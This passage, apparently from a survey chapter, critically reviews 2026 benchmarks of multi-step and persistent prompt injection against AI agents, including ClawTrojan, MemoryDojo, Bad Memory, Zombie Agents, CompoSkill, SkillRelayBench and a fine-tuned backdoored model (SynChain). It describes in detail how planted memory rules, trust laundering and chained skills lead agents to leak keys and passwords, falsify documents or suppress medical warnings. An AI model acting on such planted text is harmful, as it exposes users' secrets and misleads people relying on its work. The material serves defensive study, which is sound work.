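In the attacks described so far, a single piece of text usually causes the agent to write to its skills, memory or settings. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that do this over several steps. Its benchmark, ClawTrojan, was published in May 2026 with a defence called DASGuard and uses a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw. The attacker controls outside content that the agent reads, but not the user's requests, the system prompt, the registered skills or the model.

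In one example, a project note requires release reports to include a short diagnostic section. A configuration file that the agent reads later defines this section as text copied from a private notes file. When the user asks for a release report, the agent may copy the private text into a shared document. The attack is split between the two files, and the user's request is normal.

In another pattern, which Tan and colleagues call trust laundering, a tool response or downloaded note presents an exception to the rules as if someone had already approved it. When the user later asks for a routine update to a project document, the agent writes the exception into it as a verified rule. A later reader has little reason to question the outsider's claim, because it now appears as project policy.

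The benchmark contains 339 attack chains with 919 malicious steps between them, spread roughly evenly over coding, research, office work and general assistance. The possible harms are disclosing private information, falsifying documents, departing from the user's task and causing effects outside the workspace, such as sending a message. The outside effects are simulated, so a "sent" message is only an entry in a local file. Without any added defence, the three models that Tan and colleagues tested gave these results:

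| Model | Malicious steps that succeeded | Chains in which every malicious step succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 90.1% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0% | 74.3% |

The often-quoted 95.5% is therefore a rate per step. The second column combines results from separate runs, so it isn't a success rate for complete attacks either. Each step runs in its own sandbox with a prepared copy of the workspace, so a late step begins with the poisoned files in place whether or not the agent would have written them. In a continuous attack, the agent might save a planted rule in a weaker form or leave it out, and the later steps would start with whatever it had saved.

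The full-chain success rate also adds little information beyond the per-step rate. Chains average 919/339 ≈ 2.7 malicious steps. If each step succeeded independently 95.5% of the time, about 0.955^2.7 ≈ 88% of chains would succeed at every step, which is close to the reported 89.1%.

The way Tan and colleagues built the benchmark also favours the attacker. They ran each chain on GPT-5.4, repaired it if it did not produce the intended result, and then checked it on GLM-5.1. The rate on GPT-5.4 is therefore high partly because they kept attacks that worked on it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not used in this selection, so its 88.0% is probably a better guide to how well the attacks transfer to a new model. GPT-5.4 also judged whether each step had succeeded, and each test ran only once.

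### What this says about models that resist single injections

Tan and colleagues contrast these results with two benchmarks from 2024, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, whose attacks do not have to save anything for later use. GPT-5.4 again had no added defence, but no attack succeeded in 949 AgentDojo tests or 240 InjecAgent cases. No attack succeeded against GLM-5.1 on either benchmark, but its AgentDojo result means little because it completed fewer than 8% of the users' tasks in that test, and an agent that fails at most tasks is difficult to hijack.

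A perfect score on these older tests does not show that an agent is safe in a workspace with persistent files. GPT-5.4 rejected every injection in the two public sets but acted on most of the planted text in ClawTrojan. A developer who tests only whether an agent immediately obeys a hostile command will not find out whether it will save the same idea in its project rules.

Comparing ClawTrojan with older benchmarks doesn't establish that splitting the attack into steps explains the difference in results. Tan and colleagues suggest that models can recognise the older attacks because the injected goal stands out from the task, whereas each step of a longer attack looks harmless by itself. This is plausible, but the older attacks were also fixed in advance, while the researchers repaired the new ones until they worked on the model under test. ClawTrojan also measures success by individual steps,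 while the older tests measure whether the agent carried out the injected task.

The zeros also don't show that GPT-5.4 resists single injections in general, because they come from a fixed set of old attacks, and attackers can adapt single injections too. When GitHub tested Copilot, it found that models often did not follow malicious instructions at first, and that an attacker had to try different techniques. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the most resistant of the models GitHub examined, but the tester could still trick it reliably. These models were from 2025, and GPT-5.4 may well be harder to deceive.

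Tan and colleagues did not separate the effect of splitting an attack into steps from the effect of repairing it. To do so, researchers would have to put each of ClawTrojan's harmful goals into a single injection and give those injections the same rounds of repair on GPT-5.4. If the single injections still failed, the case for a special weakness to multi-step attacks would be much stronger.

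## How stored text regains influence in later sessions

Once an injection has reached persistent state, clearing the conversation removes only the record of how it got there. Even an agent that ignored the injection may save it for later sessions, because some memory systems store every session automatically.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MemoryDojo* with five open-source memory systems. They added an injection to one tool response in the first of a series of sessions, then gave the agent only ordinary tasks. The attacker's goals included sending an unrequested email and transferring money. After each session, the memory system processed a record of it, including the tool responses. The agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, obeyed the injection immediately in 21–25% of runs, but four of the five systems stored some version of it in 98–99% of runs. With one of these systems,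 A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 46% of runs. This is higher than the 21% rate per later task because the stored text could take effect in any of the later tasks.

### Stores that always load and stores that wait

Project instruction files and skill descriptions load in every session. According to *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT also places every saved memory in the context of each session.

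The agent reads other stores only through a search, a file access or a tool call. A typical memory search converts the user's request and every stored entry into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the few entries closest to the request.

In XSPI-Bench, Xie and colleagues found that text the agent had written to always-loaded stores re-entered the context in 100% of cases. The average was about 50% for stores that depended on retrieval, because the agent had to start a search and the search had to find the text. The benchmark's overall incorporation rate of 86.3% therefore depends heavily on its mix of stores. If the two rates were exactly 100% and 50%, about 73% of the stored text must have been in always-loaded stores (0.73 × 100% + 0.27 × 50% ≈ 86%). An agent with only a searchable memory would have had a much lower incorporation rate.

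The figure of about half also depends on what the user asks next. Pulipaka and colleagues placed false memories about a user among harmless ones and had a separate model choose which memories to show the assistant. Across tests with six assistant models, the separate model chose the false memory for 90–98% of requests on a related subject and for 3–18% of unrelated requests.

Retrieval also depends on how the memory system is built. In *MemoryDojo*, the injection came back in 90% of later tasks with A-MEM and 33% with Graphiti. A-MEM searches notes that can contain much of a session's text. Graphiti stores whole sessions, but its search returns short facts extracted from them. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the injection word for word, but the search results left it out. Another system, Memora, links each extracted fact to the session it came from, so a search that finds a harmless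 fact can bring in the whole session, including the injection.

Letta, also among the five, combines a searchable archive with a small core memory that is always in the context. The core memory helps an attacker only if the injected text gets into it. In series of up to 60 sessions on mixed tasks, the attack faded with the other four systems. With Letta, the agent still carried out the attacker's goal in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the injection. But when Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and the agent did not carry out the attacker's goal in any later task. The researchers suggest that the older memories affected what Letta promoted to its core.

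### Re-entry is not yet control

In *MemoryDojo*, an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash with Letta as its memory had the injection in its context for every later task and acted on it in 15% of them. With GPT-5.6-Luna, about a quarter of retrievals led to the attacker's goal in four of the five memory systems, and 14% did in the fifth.

The wording of the stored text made a large difference. The researchers had another model repeatedly revise the injection to suit each memory system. With Letta and GPT-5.6-Luna, the share of later tasks that retrieved the injection rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's goal rose from 24% to 64%.

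Success rates also vary with the attacker's goal. In XSPI-Bench, attacks that tried to plant false facts succeeded in 73.6% of cases on average, compared with 35.5% for attacks that tried to redirect actions and 6.8% for those that tried to alter preferences.

Xie and colleagues explain these results by two kinds of authority. A store's "exposure authority" depends on how reliably its contents reach the context. Once there, the text also needs "execution authority", and how much depends on the attack's goal. The agent only has to accept a false fact as background knowledge, but a redirected action has to change what the agent does with its tools, and an altered preference has to override its existing decision criteria. Consistent with this account, the model kept to its existing criteria in 52.7% of the failures at the activation stage.

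### Does authority explain the difference?

The three percentages are end-to-end rates, so they include attacks that failed before the model saw the stored text. In the shopping scenario, every injection that re-entered GLM-5.1's context succeeded. No preference attack succeeded, so no stored preference re-entered the context. GLM-5.1's 0% success rate for preference attacks therefore doesn't show how much authority a preference needs when the agent makes a decision.

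The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro support the explanation better. In the same scenario, about 96% of all attacks reached the later context (0.975 × 0.987). The success rate was then 100% for false facts, 92.6% for redirected actions and only 7.4% for altered preferences. Most of the altered preferences must therefore have been in the model's context without changing its choices. In the finance scenario, however, the rate for preferences was 41.2%, with a standard deviation of 27 points over three repetitions. A fixed ranking of goals by authority wouldn't predict such an increase.

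A simpler possible explanation is that the model checks stored text against the user's request, without ranking it by authority. If a user asks for the cheapest flight, a stored preference for one airline visibly conflicts with that request, but a false fact about the airline's baggage rules may not conflict with anything the agent can see.

A memory's relevance to the request may also matter more than the type of goal. Pulipaka and colleagues tested false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, and separately tested memories meant to change an agent's actions. When the memory was in the context and the request was related to it, the models followed false preferences and beliefs in 42–85% of cases and action-changing memories in 60–89%. For four of the six models, the two rates were within nine points. When the request was unrelated, the rates were 0–6% and 6–17%. So preferences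 aren't generally hard to plant, although many of these false preferences may have had no competing instruction to override.

*MemHarmBench* tests relevance more closely, using two GPT-5 agents that encountered a rule promoting one candidate in a ranking. The researchers changed only how relevant the candidate was to the requested category, keeping the rule, the evidence and the proper ranking criterion the same. Higher relevance increased how often the agents followed the rule, by 25 percentage points for one agent and 20 for the other. It also increased how often they stored the rule, by 30 and 25 points respectively, so relevance may have worked mainly by getting the rule into memory.

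In another *MemHarmBench* experiment, Claude Code followed a preference rule it had stored in an earlier session in 70% of cases with GPT-5 and 62.5% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. These rates exclude cases in which the agent did not store the rule, but they are still far above 6.8%. This may be partly because the agent is asked in the benchmark's first session to adopt a workflow convention, which makes the user seem to have approved the planted rule. If so, authority does matter, but it depends more on where the text seems to come from than on the type of goal.

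None of these experiments isolates the effect of authority. To do that, researchers would have to vary only the apparent source of the stored text and keep the goal, its relevance and its conflict with the task the same.

### Bad Memory: starting with poisoned files

In preliminary tests for *Bad Memory* (July 2026), Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues found it difficult to make agents overwrite their own memory files by showing them outside content. For the main study, they put hostile rules directly into those files, as might happen when a user copies someone else's configuration from a forum. The main study therefore did not test how hostile text gets into storage.

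They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with instruction files, notes on preferences and a small programming project. They tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Each planted rule was in a different file:

- A rule in an always-loaded instruction file told the agent to add code that reads and prints the user's private access key to every new program file.
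- A rule in a file of coding preferences told it to install an old version of a software library with known security flaws.
- A rule in a general behaviour file told it to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money.

The agent sees the second and third files only if it follows an instruction to read them. Both the goal and the file change from rule to rule, so a difference between rules could come from either or both.

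In the main sequence, the user makes a request that could trigger the planted rule in the first session, an unrelated request in the second, and a request similar to the first one in the third. Changes to the files carry over between sessions. The table gives the results over ten trials.

| Planted rule | Model | Success in first session | Success in third session | Rule still in files at the end |
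|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expose the key | Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| | Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Install the flawed library | Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| | Opus 4.7 | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Recommend the card | Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| | Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
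| | GPT-5.2 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Rates measured over ten trials can vary considerably by chance. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of trials in the first session here, but in 80% of a separate set of single-session trials using the same test. Even a result of 0% over ten trials is compatible with a true rate of about 25%.

Several of the low installation rates also overstate how well the models resisted the attack. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 rarely installed the flawed library in the third session because it was already there from the first. GPT-5.2 never installed it, but it accepted the rule as legitimate, told the user to install the library, and in one example moved the rule into AGENTS.md. The rule would then load in every session, whereas before the agent had to open a file to see it.

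Haiku 4.5 became more likely to expose the key. According to Gadgil and colleagues, the model found the key-reading code it had written in the first session and treated that code as a precedent. The injection had spread from a memory file into the project's code.

Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of a model refusing an injection without removing it. It never exposed the key, but the rule about the key was still in the file after every trial. When it noticed the credit card rule, it ignored the rule, warned the user and asked whether to delete it. The rule therefore usually stayed in the file, and a weaker model might follow it if the user later switched models. The GPT models more often deleted the rule about the key and wrote a security rule in its place.

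The credit card results also give some reason to doubt the authority explanation. The workspace contained a rule requiring brand neutrality, which Opus 4.7 cited when it refused. If an established rule like this were the main obstacle, the planted rule should have failed with every model, but GPT-5.5 followed the planted rule in 19 of 20 tests. The Codex workspace had the same general design and presumably included the neutrality rule too. At the least, models differ greatly in how they resolve a conflict between two stored instructions.

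### Surviving turnover and summaries

Memory systems discard and rewrite text. A simple system drops the oldest material when it runs out of room. Others reduce each session to a few lessons. In *Zombie Agents* (February 2026), Yang, He and colleagues studied whether an injection could survive this. They sent web-browsing agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash to poisoned pages, then gave them at least 20 unrelated tasks.

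With the simple memory, new material pushed out ordinary injections. The Zombie Agents attack persisted because its stored instruction sent the agent back to the attacker's page during later tasks, so a fresh copy entered memory before the old one dropped out. The injection was still in the context after every round of the experiment.

A searchable memory may keep the text indefinitely, but an unrelated request won't normally retrieve it. The attack therefore left many copies, each associated with different subjects, so most requests were close to at least one. About 240 copies accumulated, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were hostile.

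The researchers got this result by exposing the agent to poisoned material 300 times, using a database of 3,000 entries. For the simple memory, they used three exposures. The main experiments don't show that a single visit is enough, although the abstract describes a one-time injection becoming a persistent compromise.

Rewriting weakened the attack, which succeeded in about 77% of later tasks when the memory kept the raw history, about 12% when the agent wrote reflections on its sessions, and roughly 3–15% when it condensed them into reusable experience. Yang, He and colleagues argue that this is not a valid defence, because a hostile instruction can survive as a short rule that looks like something the agent has learned. They are right that 15% is too high for an agent that can run commands, but rewriting still cut the success rate by at least 80%. However, the attack wasn't designed specifically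 to survive summarising, and one that was might succeed more often. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that selective memory systems filter out or split up many injected entries, but that an attacker can shape the text to survive this.

An injection can also leave copies of itself in memory even if it wasn't designed to. If an agent acts on stored text, the record of that session also goes into memory. In *MemoryDojo*, about 40% of the sessions in which A-MEM retrieved the original injection's content included at least one later copy. The share rose to 63% with the revised wording. Deleting the first entry would therefore often leave copies behind.

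Even without copies, stored rules lose influence slowly. *MemHarmBench* tested the same stored preference rule after zero, two and four unrelated sessions. Among cases where the agent had stored the rule at the start, the share in which it followed the rule fell over the four sessions from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. With each model, the agent stopped following the rule in nine cases and began following it in three.

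A large store of ordinary memories gives more protection, but an attack that rarely succeeds on any single task can still succeed at least once over many tasks. When *MemoryDojo*'s agents used Memora and started with about 50 earlier conversations in memory, the attack succeeded in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs.

### Delayed triggers and the absent attacker

Stored text can remain inactive for weeks and then take effect without a timer or a secret signal. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes a poisoned memory that has no effect until the user makes an ordinary request similar to the one the attacker had in mind, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting. The search then retrieves the memory because it seems useful for the task.

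A rule in an always-loaded store can still have a delayed effect if it applies only under certain conditions. The credit card rule in *Bad Memory* applied only to questions about money, so it would have no visible effect during weeks of programming work. An attacker can choose a rarer condition, which makes the attack harder to discover by accident but less likely to happen.

The attacker doesn't have to know when the request will come. In the threat model of Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacker can't read the user's memory or take part in the later conversation, so they can only guess what the user is likely to ask and word the false memory to resemble it. The researchers combined storage, retrieval and use into one success rate. When the later request was related to the false memory, this rate was 41.0–73.9% for attacks on the assistant's general behaviour and 3.0–66.0% for attacks on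 agents' actions. With unrelated requests, no model exceeded 1% for behaviour or 5% for actions.

The range for actions is wide mainly because models differ in what they store. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only about 6% of the false memories meant to change its actions. But when such a memory was already in its context, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. A model that is good at keeping hostile text out of memory may still follow text that gets in another way.

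Some attacks need the attacker to keep something running. An attack that steals keys has to send them to a working server, and the self-renewing attack in *Zombie Agents* needs its web page to stay online. Taking down the server or the page would stop the theft or the renewal. A stored false fact or purchasing rule needs no outside connection, so it can keep working after the attacker has lost interest and the original page is gone.

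## Attacks divided among several skills

An agent often uses several skills on one task, passing the output of one to the next. *CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes an agent checking a software deployment for compliance. One of its web search results contains an injected request, worded as ordinary office work, to send outside auditors a report on the configuration. The agent picks three installed skills for the job. The first reads the configuration files, which contain database passwords. The second turns the contents into an audit report that still includes the passwords. The third emails the report to an address the attacker controls.

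A scanner rated each of the three skills safe, and none is malicious. No single skill both obtains the passwords and sends them out, so the harm occurs only when the agent connects them.

### How CompoSkill builds and tests its chains

Every chain in CompoSkill starts with a source skill that reads something sensitive and ends with a terminal skill that has an outside or lasting effect. A bridge skill between them may reformat or package the material. The possible harms are stealing data, tampering with memory, gaining extra privileges, misdirecting other agents and using up resources.

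To find promising chains, Liu and colleagues describe each skill by what it takes in and what it puts out, using seven categories such as files, network access and messages. If *O*(*a*) is the set of things that skill *a* can put out and *I*(*b*) the set that skill *b* takes in, the link from *a* to *b* has the weight

*w*(*a*, *b*) = |*O*(*a*) ∩ *I*(*b*)| / |*I*(*b*)|

which is the share of *b*'s inputs that *a* can supply. A chain's score is the product of its link weights and the risk ratings of its first and last skills. If both of those skills have the highest rating, 0.9, and the two links have weights of 1 and 0.5, the score is 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41. One awkward handover therefore lowers the score of the whole chain. The bridge skill's own risk rating doesn't count, so a harmless formatting tool can be part of a high-scoring chain.

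The benchmark has 380 work tasks for 76 professional roles, and its skills come from the 1,000 most downloaded on ClawHub, a public registry of skills for OpenClaw. Each task has three versions, for a total of 1,140 records. The first version is clean. The second contains an injection that names the skills to use, which assumes the attacker knows what the victim has installed. The third contains an injection that describes only business steps, which assumes the attacker knows only the victim's profession.

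Liu and colleagues report how often a chain forms and how often the attack succeeds. A chain forms if the agent uses the whole sequence of skills and the same sensitive material passes through it. The attack succeeds if the last step also takes effect, for example if the agent sends the email. A language model judged the runs, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand. The table gives the results for the attacker who knows only the victim's profession, on OpenClaw and on Nanobot, another open-source agent.

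| Model | Nanobot: chain formed | Nanobot: attack succeeded | OpenClaw: chain formed | OpenClaw: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.8% | 15.2% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash | 54.3% | 25.4% | 39.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 64.1% | 45.6% | 48.2% | 45.8% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 44.3% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 34.5% |

The highest success rate for any single harm was 71.1%, for data theft with DeepSeek-V4 on OpenClaw. Every model formed fewer chains on OpenClaw than on Nanobot, but 90–99% of the chains that formed there succeeded, compared with 47–71% on Nanobot. Liu and colleagues don't explain this difference.

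Knowing the victim's installed skills gave the attacker little advantage. With DeepSeek-V4 on Nanobot, the highest formation rate for any harm was 83.3% when the injection named the skills and 80.6% when it didn't.

All the skills had passed ClawHub's own audits, but stricter scanners flagged some of them. In one test on Nanobot, chains formed in 63.2% of runs without an added scanner. When the researchers removed every skill that a stricter scanner flagged, the rate fell to between 31.6% and 40.8%, depending on the scanner.

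### The effect of chain length

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of skills in the chain, using DeepSeek-V4 on Nanobot. The average attack success rate was 35.2% with two skills, 55.4% with three, 37.8% with four, 33.6% with five and 21.8% with six.

A bridge skill may help because it makes the handover look routine. Emailing an audit report is normal office work, so it is less suspicious than emailing a password file. For data theft, adding a bridge raised the formation rate from 64.9% to 80.6%. Further skills add places where the agent can fail or lose track of the plan. The success rate fell from 55.4% with three skills to 21.8% with six, an average relative drop of about a quarter for each extra skill.

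The 55.4% is about ten points higher than the table's 45.6% for the same model and harness, so this test presumably used a different selection of tasks. Its figures are more useful for comparing chain lengths than for estimating how often such an attack would work.

### Is the combination the cause?

Liu and colleagues regard the combination of skills as the root cause and the injection as only the way the attack is delivered. If they are right, defenders should control which skills an agent can use together. But if the model would do the same harm without those skills, removing one of them wouldn't help much.

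Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for dangerous pairs among 1,520 ClawHub skills. They defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. On their own, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination. These made 211,575 pairs, and an automatic check found a forbidden combination in 22.25% of them. Two language models and then a person reviewed 200 of the matches. After weighting by type, the researchers estimated that only 18.2% of the matches were real risks.

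They estimate that about 4% of pairs are really risky, although this requires an extra assumption about how the matches overlap. At that rate, someone who installed 15 of these skills at random would still have about four risky pairs out of 105.

A risky pair of skills makes an action possible, but the model still has to take it. Wang, Qian and colleagues gave several models a direct request to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for both steps in 36 of 39 trials and only the download command in the other three. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a further test that varied only the installed skills, compliance was highest, at 17 of 18 trials, when no skills were installed.

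This is evidence against the combination as the cause, but only for requests that openly ask for the harmful action. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, also tested unmodified public skills with prompts that contained only an ordinary task. One of their examples pairs a skill that loads a project's settings, including its access keys, with a skill that sends whatever data it receives to a web address. Pairs chosen because their functions complemented each other caused the intended harm in 17.0% of cases, compared with 7.1% for pairs chosen for their relevance to the harm and 3.1% for random pairs. The choice of skills therefore made a difference when nobody had asked for the harm.

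The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When the prompt included a hint about how to connect the two skills, the complementary pairs caused harm in 27.9% of cases with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The average for GPT-4o-mini depends heavily on one type of harm, the theft of SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines), which succeeded in 42.9% of cases. Without it, the average would be 4.9%.

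So a model that complies with harmful requests may need no particular skills when the request is explicit, while the available skills matter more when the request is innocent. The injections in CompoSkill fall between these cases because they contain instructions for every step but describe each one as normal work. Liu and colleagues don't report how often chains formed in the clean version of their tasks, so their results can't separate the effect of the skills from that of the request.

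Skills can also combine by lending each other credibility. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested three ways for one skill's output to affect the use of another:

- A skill that finds something, such as a file, can supply the target for a skill that acts on it. Attack success reached 33.6% with the skills combined and was close to zero with each skill alone.
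- A favourable security report from one skill can make a risky installation look justified. These attacks succeeded more than 96.5% of the time with four of the five models.
- Advice or findings from one skill can pass for permission. This raised the share of risky requests that the agent approved from 15.7% to 27.0%, although the text contained no instruction to approve anything.

### When the attacker writes the skills

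In the experiments so far, the skills were mostly harmless and the attacker supplied at most a request. An attacker who publishes skills can divide the harm among them in advance. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system that reviews prescriptions. One skill plays down drugs the patient recently stopped taking. The next lowers the severity of any interaction with those drugs, and a third drops low-priority alerts from the summary. Each change has a plausible clinical reason, but together they keep a severe warning from reaching the doctor.

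Their benchmark has 213 such cases, averaging just over three skills each. The attacks succeeded in 89.4% of runs across eight models and three harnesses. When Zhu and colleagues restored one skill to its original version in the three-skill cases, success fell to 13–18%. With two skills restored, it fell below 10%.

This is the most direct evidence that the harm can depend on every part. However, the benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked and for which three reviewers agreed that undoing any one change would remove the harm. The sharp fall therefore shows that such attacks are possible, but not that most attacks with several malicious skills depend on every part.

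### SkillRelayBench: two skills in two sessions

Zhu and colleagues tested attacks that do their damage within a single request. Liao and colleagues published SkillRelayBench in October 2026 to test attacks in which one skill saves something during the first session and another skill uses it in the second.

The benchmark has 30 work scenarios in ten fields, each with two related tasks. Liao and colleagues first built harmless skills for each scenario and confirmed that an agent could complete both tasks with them. They then made nine hostile versions of each scenario, 270 cases in all, by combining three attack patterns with three places to hide the first skill's malicious part (its instructions, its code or its other resources). They ran every case once with each of seven models, using three harnesses in all, for 1,890 runs.

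The attacker can change both skills before the user installs them, but can't see what happens afterwards or edit any files between sessions. The user's prompts are innocent and don't say which skills to use. After the first task, the researchers start a new session in a fresh container with no conversation history. The skills and the saved files remain, and simulated outside services record whatever the agent sends them.

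The three patterns differ in what the saved file passes on:

- **Passed-on instructions** (which Liao and colleagues call instruction propagation): the file contains an instruction that the user never gave. The earlier customer support example, in which a saved summary lists an extra upload as a pending action, follows this pattern.
- **Data used beyond its authorised scope** (data boundary violation): the file contains data that the agent could technically read but had no permission to use for the later task. A user asks for the records in a public folder, but the first skill's script searches the folder above it and adds private records to the database. In the next session, the second skill has the agent put all the records in a package for a contractor.
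- **False evidence** (evidence poisoning): the file contains a false statement that the agent later relies on. A software problem is still open, although customers have a way to work around it. The first skill has the agent mark such problems as resolved, and in the next session the agent writes a customer FAQ that says the problem is fixed.

When an attack uses false evidence, the saved file can look like an ordinary status list with incorrect entries, and it doesn't need to contain a command that a reader might notice.

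### Two measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the intended harm occurs, by whatever route. Merely saving the hostile text or attempting the harm and failing doesn't count. The attack chain success rate counts only runs in which the harm occurs as planned. The agent must use the two skills in their intended roles in separate sessions, the second session must use what the first saved, and the first session must not already complete the violation.

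The harm occurred in 1,223 of the 1,890 runs (64.7%), and it followed the planned chain in 948 (50.2%). In the other 275 harmful runs, some part of the chain was missing. The agent may have completed the violation in the first session, for example, or the second skill may have caused it without help from the saved file. Liao and colleagues don't say how many runs fall under each explanation.

The 64.7% figure measures how often a pair of malicious skills does damage, but 50.2% is the better figure for attacks that travel through persistent state.

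| Pattern | Attack success | Attack chain success |
|---|---|---|
| Passed-on instructions | 66.3% | 49.5% |
| Data used beyond its authorised scope | 59.5% | 40.0% |
| False evidence | 68.3% | 61.0% |

False evidence had the highest chain success rate. Liao and colleagues suggest that the saved falsehood affects the agent's judgment as soon as the agent accepts it as fact, so the agent doesn't have to accept an openly malicious request. This would fit the results of XSPI-Bench, where planted facts succeeded far more often than attempts to redirect actions.

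But false evidence was only two points ahead of passed-on instructions in overall attack success. Its lead in chain success was larger because 89% of its successful attacks followed the plan, compared with 75% for passed-on instructions and 67% for misused data. This may partly reflect how the attacks work. An FAQ can hardly repeat a false status unless something has put it in the file, whereas a malicious second skill might send data to the wrong place without a saved request.

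Hiding the first skill's malicious part in code produced the highest chain success rate, 59.0%, compared with 47.0% for other resources and 44.4% for instructions. With GPT-5.4, however, attacks that started in the instructions caused harm more often than those that started in code (76.7% against 61.1%).

### Results by model

| Harness | Model | Attack success | Attack chain success | Both user tasks completed |
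|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.4% | 61.1% | 85.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 70.4% | 56.3% | 88.9% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 68.1% | 41.5% | 69.6% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini-3.6-Flash | 75.9% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 59.3% | 53.3% | 79.3% |
| Claude Code | Haiku 4.5 | 46.7% | 35.6% | 57.4% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 55.2% | 42.6% | 77.4% |

Haiku 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate but also completed the fewest user tasks, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent didn't get far enough. Sonnet 4.6's result is more encouraging because it completed slightly more tasks than Gemini-3.6-Flash and had an attack success rate about 21 points lower.

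In 1,001 runs (53.0%), the agent completed both of the user's tasks and achieved the attacker's goal. The attack succeeded more often when the agent completed both tasks (69% of runs) than when it didn't (50%). That makes sense because these attacks use the same operations as the legitimate work. For example, an agent that never submits the summary can't submit an extra copy.

Liao and colleagues counted a task as "completed" if the agent had carried out the requested operations, even if the results were not fully correct. An agent that published an FAQ with a false status could still count as having completed its task.

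### How far the results reach

An attacker who controls both skills has a large advantage, because the second skill instructs the agent to use what the first one saved. The chain success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker who can only plant text on a web page would succeed. The benchmark also has no cases in which only one skill is hostile.

An attacker could get both skills installed by publishing them as a set. Zhu and colleagues point out that users and companies often install a whole suite from one developer with a single approval. They say they can't tell how often skills under one attacker's control end up together in practice.

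No human approved tool calls during the runs, although Liao and colleagues' defence, SkillRelayGuard, has a second model review certain operations. A person might have stopped an upload to an unfamiliar address, but would have found it harder to catch a false status in a document that the user had asked the agent to write.

GPT-5.4 judged whether each attack and each task had succeeded, and was also one of the seven models under test. It could inspect the saved files and the record of what the outside services received, which is better evidence than the agent's own account. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may still misjudge borderline cases and that, with one run per case, they can't tell how much outcomes vary by chance.

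The models are also older than today's strongest. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 and Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. Between Gemini-3.6-Flash and Gemini-3.7-Flash, attack success fell from 78.9% to 50.0% for passed-on instructions and from 74.4% to 54.4% for misused data, but barely changed for false evidence, from 74.4% to 73.3%. This is only one pair of models, so it can't establish a trend, but it hints that developers may find it easier to train a model to distrust stray instructions than to make it check every statement in its own working files.

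### SynChain: a compromised model

*SYNCHAIN* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) studies a different threat, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model itself (trains it further on chosen examples) and then distributes it as if it were trustworthy. During ordinary work, the model writes skills or notes with a hidden malicious part, and the agent later loads them as its own. The attack needs no hostile web page or third-party skill, so it isn't prompt injection, although the harm travels through the same stores of skills and notes.

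The researchers used small models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and trained them on 149 examples. Chain length here means the position of the task in which the attack must take effect, not the number of skills. Without added defences, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time at a chain length of one, roughly a third of the time at three, and 1.1% of the time at five.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to summaries and limited context, which gradually lose the hidden part. Their definition of success also contributes, because it counts an attack that acts too early as a failure. The 1.1% therefore doesn't mean an agent running on a tampered model becomes safe after five tasks.

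## Why scanners and guardrails miss these chains

Developers and skill registries rely mostly on two automated checks, scanners and guardrails. A scanner inspects a package, such as a skill, usually before anyone installs it. A guardrail is a separate classifier or model that screens text or actions while the agent works. The skills in CompoSkill had all passed their registry's audits, but agents still combined them into harmful chains. Such checks fail for four separate reasons, and a better classifier may address only one of them.

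### Checking one step at a time

A trace, or trajectory, is the record of what an agent did during a run. In the two traces below, the agent takes exactly the same actions:

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Summarise the sales file and email the summary to an outside accountant | Summarise the sales file |
| First action | Read the sales file | Read the sales file |
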